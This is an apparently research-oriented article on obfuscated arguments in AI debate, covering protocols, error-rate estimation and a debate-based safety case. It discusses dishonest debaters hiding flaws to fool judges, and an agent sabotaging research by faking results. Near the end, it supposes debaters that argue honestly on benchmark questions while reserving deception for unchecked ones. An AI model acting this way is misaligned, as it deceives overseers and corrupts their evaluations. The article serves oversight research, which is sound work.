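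Target questions may also depend more on knowledge that is hard to put into words. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% sure of many more answers than they can prove to a layperson step by step. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes gave the example of an AI model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model would have to state how well the rule worked on each half of the training data, then on each quarter, and so on. A model that learns efficiently will have retained the rule but not those figures, so neither debater could find a false one. Exam and contest questions usually come with a written solution, which makes this situation less likely.

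### Physics puzzles with known answers

The strongest evidence against obfuscated arguments being rarer on questions with checkable answers comes from the experiments in which Barnes and Christiano discovered the problem. They believed they could build such arguments for every physics puzzle they were studying, and those puzzles had known answers.

The puzzles came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that require careful thought but little mathematics. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. Barnes and colleagues looked for puzzles that attentive judges often got wrong but debaters reliably got right, and that had only one right answer for anyone who understood them. This gave them an imperfect answer key. While preparing dishonest arguments, they realised that several promising puzzles were underspecified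 and that a different answer was quite defensible. They later let debaters ask a "question-definer" what a puzzle meant.

Barnes and Christiano drew obfuscated arguments as trees. Each question has an honest and a dishonest answer, and the sub-questions beneath it support the dishonest one. One tree defends the answer "It speeds up", apparently to a puzzle about a ball on a string attached to a pole. The dishonest debater supports this answer by saying yes to two sub-questions, each of which rests on further sub-questions. The argument must contain a mistake somewhere, but at the early branches neither sub-question looks more suspicious than the other. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the mistake without examining every node.

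In the usual version of this puzzle, the string winds round the pole as the ball circles it, and the ball's speed stays the same if we ignore gravity and friction. The string always pulls at right angles to the ball's motion, so it adds no energy. A physicist can explain this in two sentences and prove that "It speeds up" is wrong, but the explanation does not identify the false node in the tree.

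The honest arguments were also long. Two trees had about 30 nodes each and covered less than half of the argument. At the bottom of these trees, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most four percentage points. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

These trees are good evidence that a known answer does not prevent obfuscation, but weak evidence about how common it is. The researchers wanted puzzles without a simple, decisive argument for the right answer, which excludes many questions where a wrong answer is easy to refute. Barnes also told Filan that the researchers had "eyeballed" the arguments and had not firmly established by experiment that the strategy works.

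She added that her ability to spot a suspicious argument depended on the subject. In mechanics, she might notice that an argument about forces was more roundabout than one about energy would be, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. If most judges are like her, obfuscated arguments will succeed more often on target questions in unfamiliar subjects, even if they are no more common in those subjects.

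### Knowing the answer without finding the flaw

An experimenter with an answer key knows which conclusion is wrong, but the honest debater still has to find the flaw in the argument for it. Barnes had this difficulty when she played both sides in a debate about two pipes squirting water. As the honest debater, she argued that without friction both jets must reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used the Bernoulli principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt water further. On the honest side, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say why.

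This was probably not obfuscation in the strict sense, because the flaw could be found. The honest side lacked the expertise, but a physicist could have answered that faster water carries more kinetic energy, which makes up for its lower pressure.

Barnes and colleagues also give a mathematical example in which more expertise would not help. Two debaters argue about how many prime numbers there are in a very large range. Both know the exact total, but within the range they can count exactly only over small stretches and have to estimate for larger ones. The dishonest debater claims a total that is eight too high, and supports it by splitting the range in half, estimating the count for each half, and raising both estimates slightly so that they add up to the false total.

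The honest debater knows that at least one of the two halves is wrong but cannot tell which, because the excess is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. If the full range contains 1,024 small ranges, the debaters must halve it ten times to reach one they can count. At most eight of the small ranges need to have a false count, so an honest debater who guesses at each step finds a false count less than 1% of the time and nearly always loses, even though the question has an exact, known answer.

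Some checkable questions have no good argument even for the right answer. Barnes and colleagues considered a puzzle about how a slinky, a loose coiled spring, behaves. Videos showed what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation. The experimenters dropped the puzzle because they did not expect debate to work when the only support for an answer is that somebody observed it. This is reasonable when testing a debate format, but it removes questions that resemble the harder target questions. An experimenter could include such questions by using experimental results or forecasts whose outcomes are now known.

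#### The classification of finite simple groups

Checkable questions can also have extremely long arguments. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete runs to more than 10,000 pages. Mathematicians announced in the early 1980s that they had finished it, but the part about one family, the quasithin groups, relied on an incomplete manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages.

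Many mathematicians treated the proof as complete for years while a large piece was missing, so a dishonest debater might well be able to hide a fatal error in a proof of this length. The gap itself was not an obfuscated argument, because the theorem is true and nobody was trying to defend a false conclusion.

Computers can check long proofs once someone has formalised them. In 2012, a team led by Georges Gonthier did this for the odd order theorem, a part of the classification of finite simple groups whose original proof fills about 250 pages. An experimenter could plant an error in the prose version of such a proof and tell the debaters that it is there but not where. Whether the flawed proof counts as an obfuscated argument would depend on how much computing power the honest debater has to search for the error.

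In their earlier account, Barnes and colleagues were fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics, and they cited proofs about formal versions of debate. But those proofs assume a debater with unlimited computing power, who can find the error in an argument of any length.

### Prover-estimator debate

Theorists have tried to work out when debate can succeed even though the honest side cannot find the flaw. In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed, Alice, the prover, defends an answer, and Bob, the estimator, only has to give sensible probabilities. It works as follows:

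1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives his probability that the claim is true. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities picks one combination, and a fixed rule determines whether the main claim would then be true. Alice gains points if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
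5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and the procedure repeats from step 2. After the last round, the judge rules on the remaining sub-claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far off Bob was and whether she named the right direction.

Suppose Alice argues that RSA-2048 is prime. In fact, RSA-2048 has exactly one prime factor below its square root. Alice divides the numbers up to the square root into ten ranges that look equally likely to contain this factor, and claims that none of them does.

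Bob cannot say which claim is false, but he is sure that the number is not prime, so he starts by giving a 0% probability that it is prime. He then gives a 10% probability to each of the ten combinations in which exactly one range contains the factor. Each range taken separately has a 90% chance of being free of factors, but there is no chance that all ten are. This agrees with his starting estimate, so Alice gains nothing in step 4.

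She can still pick a range and say that Bob's 90% is too low. If the judge could test that range directly, she would gain 0.1 points nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 points the other time, for an average of zero. To do better, she would need information about the factor's location that Bob doesn't have.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that there are always probabilities that Alice can exploit by only a small amount on average. Bob can compute them with not much more computing power than she uses. The result is limited because the number of combinations doubles with every additional sub-claim, so Alice can use only a few at a time. The proof also shows only that suitable probabilities exist, and its method for constructing them uses the true answers, which nobody has for target questions.

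The guarantee also holds only on average over a given set of questions. Bob's probabilities could be excellent on a test set of school mathematics and poor on questions about AI safety. Even if developers used this protocol, low error on checkable questions would not guarantee low error on the target questions.

### Stability

The protocol works poorly when Alice is right. Suppose the number is prime and all ten of her claims are true. Bob can again give 0% for the main claim and 90% for each range. He is completely wrong about the main claim, but only ten percentage points off on each sub-claim. Whichever range Alice picks, she gains only 0.1 points for exposing his error.

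Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore make each round worth more than the last, by a factor *ρ*. How large *ρ* has to be depends on how quickly small errors in the sub-claims can add up to a large error in the conclusion. They call an argument *ρ*-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρ* × *ε* of being wrong.

In the example, each sub-claim has a 10% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so *ρ* is 10, the worst possible value for ten sub-claims. An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this by considering each sub-claim's probability separately.

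Instability hurts only an honest Alice, who may be unable to earn a useful reward for a correct but unstable argument. With this protocol, a test set of stable arguments would therefore mainly understate false rejections on the target questions. In ordinary debate, a judge may trust an argument because nobody has found a flaw in it, so such a test set would also understate false acceptances.

Alice needs only one stable argument, and she may be able to choose it. To defend a large change to a program, she could claim that every line is correct, but then a single bad line would refute her argument. Or she could defend the same change with many overlapping tests, which would still show that the program probably works if Bob doubted any one of them.

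### Sensitive arguments

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol based on the same property, which they call sensitivity. Alice says whether each of her sub-claims is true or false. Bob calculates *ρ* from the structure of her argument, and she loses immediately if *ρ* is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, favouring those that matter more to the conclusion. They repeat the process with that sub-claim until they reach one that the judge can decide.

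Bob never has to know which sub-claim is false. If the conclusion is wrong, his random pick lands on a false sub-claim with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*. Their example of a majority among 99 published papers shows how much this can vary:

| Alice's argument | Errors needed to overturn it | *ρ* | Chance that Bob picks a false sub-claim | Average number of debates to expose her, three levels deep |
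|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of the 99 papers support the claim | 17 | about 4 | at least 26% | about 60 |
| 50 of the 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 50 | at least 2% | 125,000 |
| A proof with 99 steps, all of them necessary | 1 | 99 | at least 1% | about 970,000 |

The value for the 66 papers comes from asking how an error could go unnoticed. If the 17 bad papers are randomly distributed among the 66, each paper has a 26% chance of being wrong, while the conclusion is certain to be wrong, making it about four times as likely to be wrong as any single paper.

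The last column gives worst cases and assumes that each sub-claim splits into further sub-claims in the same way as the main claim. The chance of choosing the sub-claim that contains the error is only 1/*ρ* at each level, so the chance of doing so at all *d* levels is 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better when the only way to learn whether a bottom-level claim is true is to ask a human to judge it. To be right at least 90% of the time, a checker needs at least 0.8 × *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> human judgments. For the three-level arguments in the table, that is about 50 judgments for the 66 papers and about 776,000 for the proof. Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, these results hold for each question individually, so they do not depend on which questions the experimenter chose.

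The lower bound does not apply if the honest debater can find the flaw another way. A faulty program may be an extremely fragile argument, since one bad line can break it, but a critic who finds a failing input can refute it immediately. Obfuscation therefore requires both an argument that a few errors can overturn and an honest debater who cannot find those errors. These conditions depend on how the argument breaks into parts and what the debaters know, not on whether the experimenter has an answer key.

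#### Planting sub-questions with known answers

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes another remedy, in which known answers do help. In the RSA example, Bob could multiply two primes he chose and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy wrongly says no, the debate continues on this planted question, and Bob can win by revealing the factor. If the copy answers correctly, Alice has shown she can solve problems of this kind, and Bob has to find a flaw in her original argument.

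This works only if Bob can create sub-questions that look like the real ones and have answers that only he knows. That is easy with products of primes but impossible for some other problems. In a reply to a comment, one of the researchers said they did not know how to make the protocol work in general. The protocol requires known answers to the sub-questions, and an answer key to the main question does not include them.

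### Which questions have fragile arguments

Questions with and without an answer key can have any of these kinds of argument:

| Argument | Example with an answer key | Example of a target question |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws are easy to show | Whether a program solves a contest problem | Whether an AI-written summary misrepresents its sources |
| Flaws are hard to find, but it takes many to overturn the answer | Whether most published trials of an old drug found a benefit | Whether many separate experiments support a new theory |
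| Flaws are hard to find, and one is enough | Whether a very long proof is valid, once a computer has checked it | Whether a huge AI-written program is free of hidden backdoors |

Obfuscation is mainly a danger for questions in the bottom row. Most debate experiments have used short stories, exam questions and contest problems, which belong mostly in the top row, so obfuscated arguments have probably been rarer in these experiments than they would be on a typical mix of target questions. But this is because of the kind of question researchers chose, and they could choose others.

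The bias could also run the other way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise the hope that every relevant problem either depends precisely on every sub-claim, as mathematical proofs do, or rests on a lot of noisy evidence, as most scientific knowledge does. Debaters could then supply computer-checkable proofs for the mathematics and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. If this is right, and many target questions are about scientific evidence, an experimenter who tested debate on long prose proofs would meet more obfuscation than a developer would on the target questions.

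However, scientific evidence is often less independent than it looks. If 40 of the 66 papers supporting a claim use the same data set, and the data are faulty, all 40 may be wrong. Bob would probably pick one of those papers, but he would still have to show what was wrong with it, and the argument that the data are sound may be long and fragile. Questions about safety can be fragile for a different reason. A single dangerous flaw makes the claim that a system has none false, however much evidence there is that the rest of the system works.

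Many target questions also ask for the best available plan or design, which allows a weaker kind of obfuscation. In the comments on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one of the researchers suggests that this is common. Alice presents the best answer she has found, and both debaters suspect that more work would produce a better one. Bob can usually win such a debate if he has more time or computing power than Alice. The experimenter can therefore run the debate twice, giving the extra resources to a different side each time, and see whether the verdict changes. This test is less useful for factoring, where a debater can do a huge amount of work and still have no result to present.

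The experiments with known answers do not provide a rate of obfuscation to compare with a rate on target questions. The reviews of failed debates by Michael and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues had no category for obfuscation, and Guan and Hou did not measure it directly. Barnes and Christiano built examples of obfuscated arguments but did not count how often debaters would produce them unprompted.

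Researchers could make part of the comparison without an answer key. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob calculates *ρ* from Alice's statements about which sub-claims are true, so he does not need to know whether she is right. An experimenter could calculate *ρ* for arguments on both test and target questions to see whether the target arguments are more fragile. This would overstate the danger wherever debaters can easily find the flaws, as in many short programs. It would also require debaters to state exactly how their sub-claims combine to support the conclusion, which is much harder for a judgment about the safety of a new model than for a count of published papers.

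## Estimating the error rate on questions that cannot be checked

Developers want to know how often the judge is wrong on target questions, but experimenters can count errors only on questions with verified answers. To estimate the first error rate from the second, they need to know what share of target questions are susceptible to obfuscated arguments, which nobody has measured. They can still calculate how much a given share would change the estimate and design experiments to narrow the range of plausible shares.

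### The bias formula

Let *s* be the share of questions on which a dishonest debater could make an obfuscated argument, *b* the judge's error rate on those questions, and *a* its error rate on all the others. As in the earlier formula, the overall error rate is a weighted average:

*s* × *b* + (1 − *s*) × *a* = *a* + *s* × (*b* − *a*).

Suppose *a* and *b* are the same for test and target questions and only *s* differs. Subtracting the test rate from the target rate gives the bias, which is the amount by which the test rate is too low:

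bias = (*s* on target questions − *s* on test questions) × (*b* − *a*).

The table uses invented rates of 50% for *b* and 8% for *a*. At these rates, each extra percentage point of *s* adds 0.42 percentage points to the error rate.

| Share of questions that admit an obfuscated argument | Error rate | Bias if the share on test questions is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.8% | 0 points |
| 5% | 10.1% | 1.3 points |
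| 20% | 16.4% | 7.6 points |
| 50% | 29.0% | 20.2 points |

A dishonest debater may never find an obfuscated argument, even when the question allows one. The rate *b* therefore averages over debates with and without such an argument, and it can rise as debaters get better at building them. An experimenter who measures *b* with untrained debaters will probably underestimate it.

The ordinary error rate *a* may also be higher on target questions. The full formula is then

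bias = (difference in *s*) × (*b* − *a*) + *s* × (difference in *b*) + (1 − *s*) × (difference in *a*),

where each difference is the target value minus the test value, *b* − *a* uses the test values, and *s* on its own is the target share. If *s* is 20% on target questions and *a* is 15% instead of 8%, the last term adds 5.6 points, almost as much as the 7.6 points that come from obfuscation.

Harder questions can raise ordinary errors in this way. According to *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), the best AI judges were more than 90% accurate on a benchmark of written proofs. But GPT-5 accepted seven (15%) of 48 flawed proofs of two hard olympiad problems. With so few proofs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 27%, so this result only suggests that errors rise on harder questions.

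### Why the result should be a range

A large test set gives a good estimate of *a*, once the experimenter has corrected for errors in the answer key, but a much less precise estimate of *b*. If 2% of 1,000 test questions admit an obfuscated argument, only 20 debates can be used to estimate *b*, and a judge who gets ten of them wrong could have a true error rate anywhere from 30% to 70%. Experimenters can build more such questions around a secret, such as the factors of a large number, but judges may treat the resulting obfuscated arguments differently from natural ones. A careful review of test debates can also give a rough value of *s* for the test questions, but no test set can provide *s* for the target questions.

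The estimate should therefore be a range. If *a* stays at 8% while *b* varies from 30% to 70% and *s* from 5% to 50%, the target error rate is between 9.1% and 39%. Most of that width comes from the variation in *s*.

The developer can also turn the calculation round and ask how large *s* would have to be to matter. With *a* at 8% and *b* at 50%, an error rate of 15% corresponds to

*s* = (15 − 8) ÷ (50 − 8) = 1/6.

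A developer who can tolerate a 15% error rate only needs to know whether fewer than one in six target questions allow an obfuscated argument, which may be easier to establish than the exact share.

*UQ* (2025) built AI checkers to accept or reject answers to 500 questions that nobody had answered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The paper first tested the checkers on difficult exam questions with known answers, where 31% of the answers that the main checker accepted were right. The main checker then accepted answers to 144 of the unanswered questions. People managed to assess 91 of these answers and confirmed that ten (11%) were correct.

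The share of all 144 answers that are right could be as low as 7%, if the 53 unassessed answers are all wrong, or as high as 44%, if they are all right. The assessed answers are probably not typical, because it is easier to prove an answer wrong than right.

Even if the true figure is 11%, the checker could be as reliable as before. On the exam questions, it accepted about 34% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones, and 13% of all the answers were right. If those acceptance rates stayed the same but only 4% of the answers were right, the share of accepted answers that are right would fall from 31% to 11%. A change in the mix of cases can therefore explain the whole drop, just as a change in *s* can raise the error rate of a judge whose *a* and *b* stay the same.

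### Withholding the decisive evidence

Experimenters can run debates on the same questions twice, once with the decisive evidence available and once without it. The answers and debaters also stay the same, so the difference in error rates shows how much the judge depends on that evidence.

The result depends on who loses access to the evidence. If only the judge does, the debaters can still quote it, as they do in debates about stories the judge cannot read. To imitate obfuscation, the experimenter has to hide the evidence from both debaters but tell them which answer is right. The honest debater then knows that the other side's answer is wrong but cannot show why.

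A small experiment in 2026 varied the judge's access. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, covering their politics, history and unresolved problems. The researcher then generated 106 questions, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one, that required combining several facts. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy compared with its rival's. Because the continents were fictional, no model could remember the answers from training.

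Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, both able to read the full description, debated each question three times, with three rounds per debate. The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The judge could not read the description, but it could ask a fact-checker, also Llama 3.3 70B, whether the description supported particular statements from the debate. The fact-checker answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

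| Fact-checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

A few fact-checks made the judges worse. The larger judge made about six mistakes in 318 debates without any checks and about 30 with two. The researcher read the debates that judges got right without fact-checks but wrong with them, and found two main causes:

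- **A true statement failed the check.** The judge asked about something the honest debater had said that was true or nearly true, and the fact-checker said no. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a group had paid a penalty without dispute. The text said that the group had paid but did not mention a dispute, so the answer should have been "not addressed". This caused about 60% of the larger judge's new errors.
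- **An irrelevant statement passed.** The judge confirmed something true that the dishonest debater had said, and wrongly took this as support for the conclusion. This caused about 80% of the smaller judge's new errors.

A better fact-checker would remove many errors of the first type. The second type is more worrying for debate, because a dishonest debater could fill an argument with true statements that do not support its conclusion, and spot checks would then make the argument look stronger. An obfuscated argument has a similar advantage, since almost all of its steps are correct.

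The experiment also shows that error rates do not have to fall steadily as the judge gets more evidence. An experimenter who measured only the two extremes, no access and 20 checks, would have found almost no errors at either and missed the rise in between. The figure for 20 checks is uncertain because it comes from only 39 debates. A judge with a true error rate of 7% would have about a 6% chance of making no mistakes in 39 debates.

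The debates do not show how often obfuscation occurs. Both debaters could read the whole one-page description, so an honest debater could find any flaw. The larger judge was right 98% of the time without seeing any of the text, which suggests that the wrong answers were hard to defend. The experiment also had no baseline without a debate. In the published example, the right answer includes specific figures and the wrong one does not, so a judge might have guessed correctly from the wording.

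Hiding the evidence from the debaters as well would come closer to obfuscation but could overstate *b*. A debater with enough time could find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. But if the experimenter deletes the only sentence that proves an answer, the debaters cannot recover it by searching, and the honest side may have no good argument.

### Comparing long and short proofs

Another design varies the length of the argument while keeping the answer equally certain. A computer can check a formal proof with 1,000 steps as reliably as one with ten. The experimenter can take proofs of both lengths from the same subject, plant one error in half of them, and have AI systems debate whether each proof is valid.

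*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes suitable proofs, which use abstract symbols with no real-world meaning, so models cannot rely on what they know about the subject. Models did very well when they only had to say whether a proof was correct, but much worse when they had to justify the verdict in detail. A debater with this weakness would often know that a proof is flawed but be unable to say where.

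A longer proof makes the flaw harder to find only if the honest debater cannot check every step. If it has time to check ten steps chosen at random, it is certain to find the flaw in a ten-step proof but has only a 1% chance of finding it in a 1,000-step proof. The experimenter therefore has to hold the debater's computing power constant and report it, because a debater with 100 times as much could check all 1,000 steps.

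Longer proofs can also make a judge lose track of definitions or misread a correct objection. To separate these mistakes from failures to find the flaw, the experimenter can, in half of the debates, tell the honest debater where the flaw is. Suppose judges accept 40% of flawed long proofs when the debater has to search for the flaw and 15% when it is told the location. For short proofs, suppose the rates are 12% and 10%. Failure to find the flaw then accounts for 25 points of the error rate on long proofs and two points on short ones. The remaining 15 and 10 points are mistakes judges make even when the honest debater knows where the flaw is.

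This design can mislead because planted errors differ from obfuscated arguments. Changing one line at random may leave an obvious contradiction, while a dishonest debater would choose a place where nothing looks suspicious. The test would be harder if one AI system planted the errors and was rewarded when another failed to find them. Results from proofs could also overstate the problem on target questions with many independent pieces of evidence.

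### Scoring debates when the answer arrives

Experimenters can also hold debates on open questions, record the verdicts and wait for the answers. Like target questions, these questions have no answer key at the time of the debate.

Mathematics produced a lot of material in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that a researcher working with Claude models settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November. Four days later, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices, is 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that this value contradicts the long-held conjecture that the exponent is 2. A judge who had followed that conjecture in an earlier debate would have chosen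 the wrong answer. Such cases are valuable because the wrong side would have had respectable arguments.

The questions that get answered are not a random sample. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of the original 4,000. Suppose someone had held debates on all 4,000 and the judge was wrong on 20% of the 234. The judge's overall error rate would be about 1% if it was right on every unsolved problem, and about 95% if it was wrong on every one. To narrow this range, the experimenter has to assume something about the problems that remain open, which are probably harder.

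How a problem was solved also matters, because a wrong answer has a short refutation when a single counterexample settles the question, even if nobody knew the counterexample during the debate. This was the case for 78 of the 372 results. Most of the others were general proofs, which makes this collection more useful for studying long arguments than a set of programming problems would be. The answers are fairly secure, since 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn only three of the 372 and repaired 14 others.

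More fundamentally, debates on open problems may not test obfuscation. An argument counts as obfuscated only if both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong, and on a truly open problem neither may know. The judge's mistakes would then show how debate works when neither debater knows the answer.

The experimenter can avoid this by waiting until the solution appears, then holding the debate between models trained before that date. The experimenter tells both debaters the answer but not the proof. For example, one could be told that the exponent is 9/4 and have to rebut an argument that it is 2. For studying tasks that are hard to supervise, Bowkis and colleagues recommend using completed research that is more recent than a model's training data. They note that more such research is available for older, weaker models.

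Researchers have to check carefully when each paper first appeared. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a set of biomedical tasks, uses only papers that first appeared after June 2026, the latest knowledge cutoff among the models it tests. It excludes 95 candidate papers because earlier versions were already online. It does not rely on telling the models to ignore later discoveries, because models still use that knowledge when it is relevant.

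Outside mathematics, it can also be hard to tell whether a question is open. For *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a researcher searched for follow-up evidence on 200 biomedical questions, and the search changed the status label of 56.5% of them. An experimenter who trusted the original papers could have treated many settled questions as open.

### Estimating accuracy from the debaters' rewards

Prover-estimator debate, in which Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's claims, offers a way to estimate accuracy without an answer key. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on the average reward that Alice can earn against a sufficiently good Bob. Rearranging it gives

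share of Alice's answers that are right ≥ *ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> × (Alice's average reward − *η*).

Here *ρ* is the agreed limit on how fragile her arguments may be, *d* is the depth of the debate, and *η* is a small allowance for imperfections in Bob's probabilities. A developer could therefore run debates on the target questions themselves, average Alice's rewards and calculate a minimum accuracy. This would also cover obfuscated arguments, since Alice earns little from flaws she cannot locate.

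The difficulty is that the average reward must be measured very precisely. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, the multiplier is 256, so five percentage points of accuracy correspond to a difference of only 0.0002 in the average reward. If individual rewards typically vary by about 1, measuring the average that precisely would take roughly 25 million debates. The allowance *η* would have to be just as small, which requires a very well-trained Bob. If Bob plays badly, Alice can earn high rewards with wrong answers, and the calculated minimum is not valid. In Guan and Hou's training runs, Bob's probabilities never became reliable. Finally, "right" in this formula means right according to the human judgments at the bottom of the debate, so the formula does not count mistakes that people make consistently.

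### What a safety case requires

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages research, for example by faking results.

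The argument has four parts:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit, *ε*, while the agent is in use.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Obfuscated arguments threaten the second part. Buhl and colleagues want to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as an imaginary procedure that explores every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each one. If obfuscated arguments win debates, debate will not match the procedure this closely, because the procedure would find the flaw that the debaters miss. Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate to prevent this, and list whether obfuscated arguments emerge in practice as an open question for experiments.

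Error rates from checkable questions have the narrower role of testing whether people judge the final, simple claims well, which the full procedure needs to be reliable. Buhl and colleagues suggest running this test in fields such as mathematics, but acknowledge that the results may not carry over to fields where nobody can check the answers. They expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they worry mainly about systematic ones. In a follow-up post, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, researchers at UK AISI look for changes to debate that would partly protect it from such errors.

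The fourth part shows how a developer could use an error rate to decide whether to approve a system. Buhl and colleagues ask how many bad actions sabotage would require and how many the agent could take in one run. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and sabotage requires 150 bad ones. At the 8.8% error rate from the earlier example, the developer would expect 88 bad actions and might approve the system. If half of the agent's real tasks allow obfuscated arguments, the error rate is 29% and the expected number of bad actions is 290, which is more than sabotage requires.

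### When debaters can choose where to fail

An average error rate does not show which questions the errors fall on. If 2% of an agent's tasks are critical and its overall error rate is 1%, the agent could be wrong on half of the critical tasks and right on everything else.

Buhl and colleagues allow for this by assuming that every remaining error is as harmful as possible. The average error rate is then enough in what they call a low-stakes setting, where harm requires more bad actions than the agent can take in one run and separate runs cannot work together. If a single bad action could be disastrous, the argument fails even when the developer has measured the average carefully. They suggest that the remaining errors might mostly be minor, because people may be better at catching serious ones. But a system trying to cause harm would look for serious errors that people miss.

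Repeating a debate can reduce the risk of error less than the average error rate suggests. Under one proposal, the developer runs several debates about the agent's final paper and uses the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate has an independent 10% chance of accepting a bad paper, five debates reduce the risk to one in 100,000. But an average of 10% could also mean that one bad paper in ten contains an obfuscated argument that fools the judge every time, in which case five debates would leave the risk at 10%. To tell these cases apart, experimenters need to repeat debates on the same question and report how often the errors recur.

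Errors can also be linked across questions. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all support the safety of a new model but share an unrecognised assumption. If that assumption is false, all ten may fail. They conclude that existing debate protocols do not handle such shared errors well enough to assess a whole body of safety evidence.

Debaters might also behave differently on test questions. One that recognises a benchmark question could argue honestly and save its obfuscated arguments for questions without an answer key. The measured value of *b* would then be too low, even if the experimenter had estimated *s* perfectly. The safety case therefore needs evidence that debaters are not holding back winning strategies, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to obtain it reliably.

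A guarantee that held for each question would be stronger than one that held only on average. With prover-estimator debate, training can leave a small share of questions on which Alice does better by lying. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does, so a debater cannot gain by choosing which questions to lie on. This guarantee requires enough repeated debates on each question to catch a false claim. The proof also uses human judgment as the standard of truth, so a debater could still steer towards simple claims that people consistently get wrong, and the resulting verdict would not count as an error.
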